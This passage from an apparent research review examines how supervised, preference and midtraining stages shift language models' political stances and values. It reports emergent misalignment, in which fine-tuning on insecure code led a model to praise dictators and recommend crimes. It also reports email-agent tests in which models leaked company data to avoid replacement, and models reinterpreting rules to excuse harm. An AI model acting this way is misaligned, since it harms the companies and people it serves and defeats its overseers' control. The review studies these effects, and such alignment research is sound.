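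The models took on the stance of their example answers early in training. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and left the probability of a neutral one almost unchanged. Developers use both collections to teach general instruction-following, so they could give a model political stances without meaning to.

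The next stage trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues compared DPO, PPO (a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model), and SimPO (a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version). The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on a popular preference dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
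|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That description fits DPO's effect on support, but SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the 0.15 they count as a real effect of training on Alpaca. The claim that preference training leaves stances unchanged is therefore too strong, even for ordinary data.

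They explain the small changes by the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took the same side and differed in style. To test this, they wrote pairs that took opposite sides on 9,453 prompts. DPO then raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive, and moved the model only partway when they were opposed. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO barely moved the model at all. PPO maximises

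$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the answers the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave before this stage. Lowering $\beta$ makes moving cheaper, and the stance then shifted more. So a stance that survives PPO may owe its survival to the penalty and not to any firmness of its own.

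If Meta's training worked the same way, Tam's Llama learned its balanced openings mostly from the example answers it was trained on first. This would be easy to check if Meta had released the intermediate versions.

### The pull back towards pretraining

A stance can also weaken under training that has nothing to do with it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models are elastic: under further training, they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They treat training as data compression and derive a relation like the one for springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less. If a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to dataset $i$ by $\Delta_i$, then, up to constant factors,

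$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

If the pretraining set $D_1$ is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set $D_2$, further training worsens the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. In experiments, aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then slowly as the model neared its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

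The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data at once and that the datasets are unrelated. In practice, training happens in sequence, and political answers overlap heavily with pretraining text. The relation also describes how well a model predicts a dataset, not which motive it acts on. Baines and colleagues' model retained knowledge of the charter after the 164 examples, as the relation would suggest for such a large set of documents, but its decisions changed.

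A neutral instruct model that reverted to its pretrained behavior would presumably take whichever political side the prompt suggested, as Tam's base model did. It would look conservative to one user and progressive to another, so reverting needn't move a model left or right overall.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) supports teaching values through documents by citing Ji and colleagues' finding that behaviour learned in pretraining lasts longer than behaviour learned in fine-tuning. But *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that compassion values taught through midtraining documents degraded under later post-training, by an amount that varied by domain. It also cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on computer code damaged safety training less than fine-tuning on general chat or helpfulness data, because code prompts have little in common with safety data. By the same reasoning,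 training a model to write customer-service replies might disturb its political hedging more than training it to write software.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

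One explanation is that training on bad advice changes what kind of author the model imitates. Nadaf looked for that author in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct by having the model read identical responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave four directions each for medicine, finance, sport and code. These sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, and they were in the model before any harmful training.

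Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice. Without ablation, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf ablated the shared directions throughout training, none were, while ablating the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

Ablating the directions after training was much less effective, removing only about 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The directions seem to matter more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it. An experimenter who tested only the finished model could conclude that they played a modest part, even though the change would not have happened without them. Similarly, a political stance that survives the ablation of a direction could still have depended on that direction during training.

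The drop to zero is weaker evidence for a specific mechanism than it appears. The random directions matched the shared ones in number but not in how much of the activation they carried. The ablated model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so the ablation may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The measures of bad advice and misalignment overlap, so these two results aren't independent. Nadaf's models also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and code presented as educational, since the educational code led to misaligned answers at least as often.

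Other evidence does support a shared direction. Three models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports shifted in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Nadaf also cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, who found that ablation during training reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. In a single training run, when they pushed a model away from the direction rather than removing the direction, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, apparently because training compensated for the push.

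Several 2026 papers question how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended on minor properties of the training data. Much of the apparent immediate recovery after a few good examples came from differences in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The study found little evidence of stable internal signatures. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the similarity of representations to examine whether broad misalignment is surprising given the base model. It cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

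Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. The rates usually reported also depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. These results make it unlikely that one shared direction accounts for all misalignment, which fits the 36% that Nadaf removed after training.

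Political spillover could have the same source. Right-leaning answers about race suggest a right-leaning author, who would also have views on science. To test this, researchers could find the directions that separate conservative from progressive speakers of the same text, ablate them while training on one topic, and check whether answers on other topics stay the same.

### Teaching the reasons

A model that learns only a list of approved answers may, after further training or in an unfamiliar situation, adopt a different rule that fits the same answers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to prevent this by teaching the reasons first. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, one by a concern for affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the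 same conversations, which taught those cheese preferences. Although the fine-tuning was identical, the first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

A larger test measured how often models working as email agents took harmful actions, such as leaking company data to avoid replacement. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Li and colleagues also compared bare rules with rules plus explanations and with rules plus more detailed subrules of the same total length. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse harm. In Qwen 2.5 32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

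In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do something unethical. The rate of misaligned actions in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on examples in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well with far less data, even though the assistant faced no dilemma itself.

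In these results, the effect of the reasons is hard to separate from the effect of the answers' quality. The advice examples went through a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of Claude's intended character. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewrite may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have improved the answers in many other ways.

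Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. But their reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a harder test. Researchers trained versions of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning without any safety training. The differences between the versions mostly faded in realistic conversations and agent tasks, and on one test the model given bad examples behaved better. These results don't contradict Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because the two companies used different documents and different later training.

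Baines and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about relying on explanations alone. When later examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. In another test, a model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

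OpenAI has also tried rewarding good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and fairness into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one with the same amount of training. When the team later fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's did. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on the traits.

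### Personas

Giving a model a persona can change its political answers a lot. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven instruct models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas, most of which described a job, background or interests. The resulting positions covered 14–35% of the compass in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and up to 49% in those with 70 billion or more.

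Answering as a Texan rancher or a union organiser takes knowledge of what such people tend to think, and larger models have more of it. Their answers under these personas are therefore not evidence that they hold their own stances more loosely. An earlier study, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024), found that the spread of personas across the political compass was very similar from model to model and did not match the models' default positions. This suggests that the personas drew on knowledge the models shared.

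The team also added explicit political labels to the personas. A right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, usually further than a left-libertarian label did. Part of the difference is due to the models' starting positions. A model that starts at −6 on a scale from −10 to +10 can move 4 points to the left and 16 to the right. But starting positions can't explain why the left-libertarian label moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics. The label may have evoked the American sense of "libertarian", which implies support for free markets. All the largest models moved as intended.

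In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) found that prompts had a much smaller effect. They fine-tuned three models to express positions from progressive left to conservative right, using tasks such as completing party manifestos and interpreting bills in Congress. Fine-tuning had a marked effect, and explicit prompts added only minor refinements. A political label may be enough to change "agree" to "disagree", but completing a manifesto takes more detailed knowledge of a party's views.

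Training can make a model resist some personas and still accept others. Prompts to play a harmful character worsened the health answers of Jagadeesh and colleagues' model less than those of the comparison model. Prompts for helpful answers worked equally well on both. Political personas are a harder case because developers don't want models to resist all of them. Under OpenAI's stated aims, a model that writes a conservative speech on request is working as intended. It would fail if it kept the persona's views when a user later asked for a balanced answer.

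*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) ranks a model's values on a single scale of durability, according to the weakest intervention that will shift them. It describes some values as immune to partial fine-tuning, so that only new pretraining could change them. "Immune" is a strong word for a value that has survived particular training runs, given how much 164 well-chosen examples changed in the shipping experiment. The scale also counts a value as loosely held if a prompt can shift it, even when fine-tuning would barely change the model's default answers.
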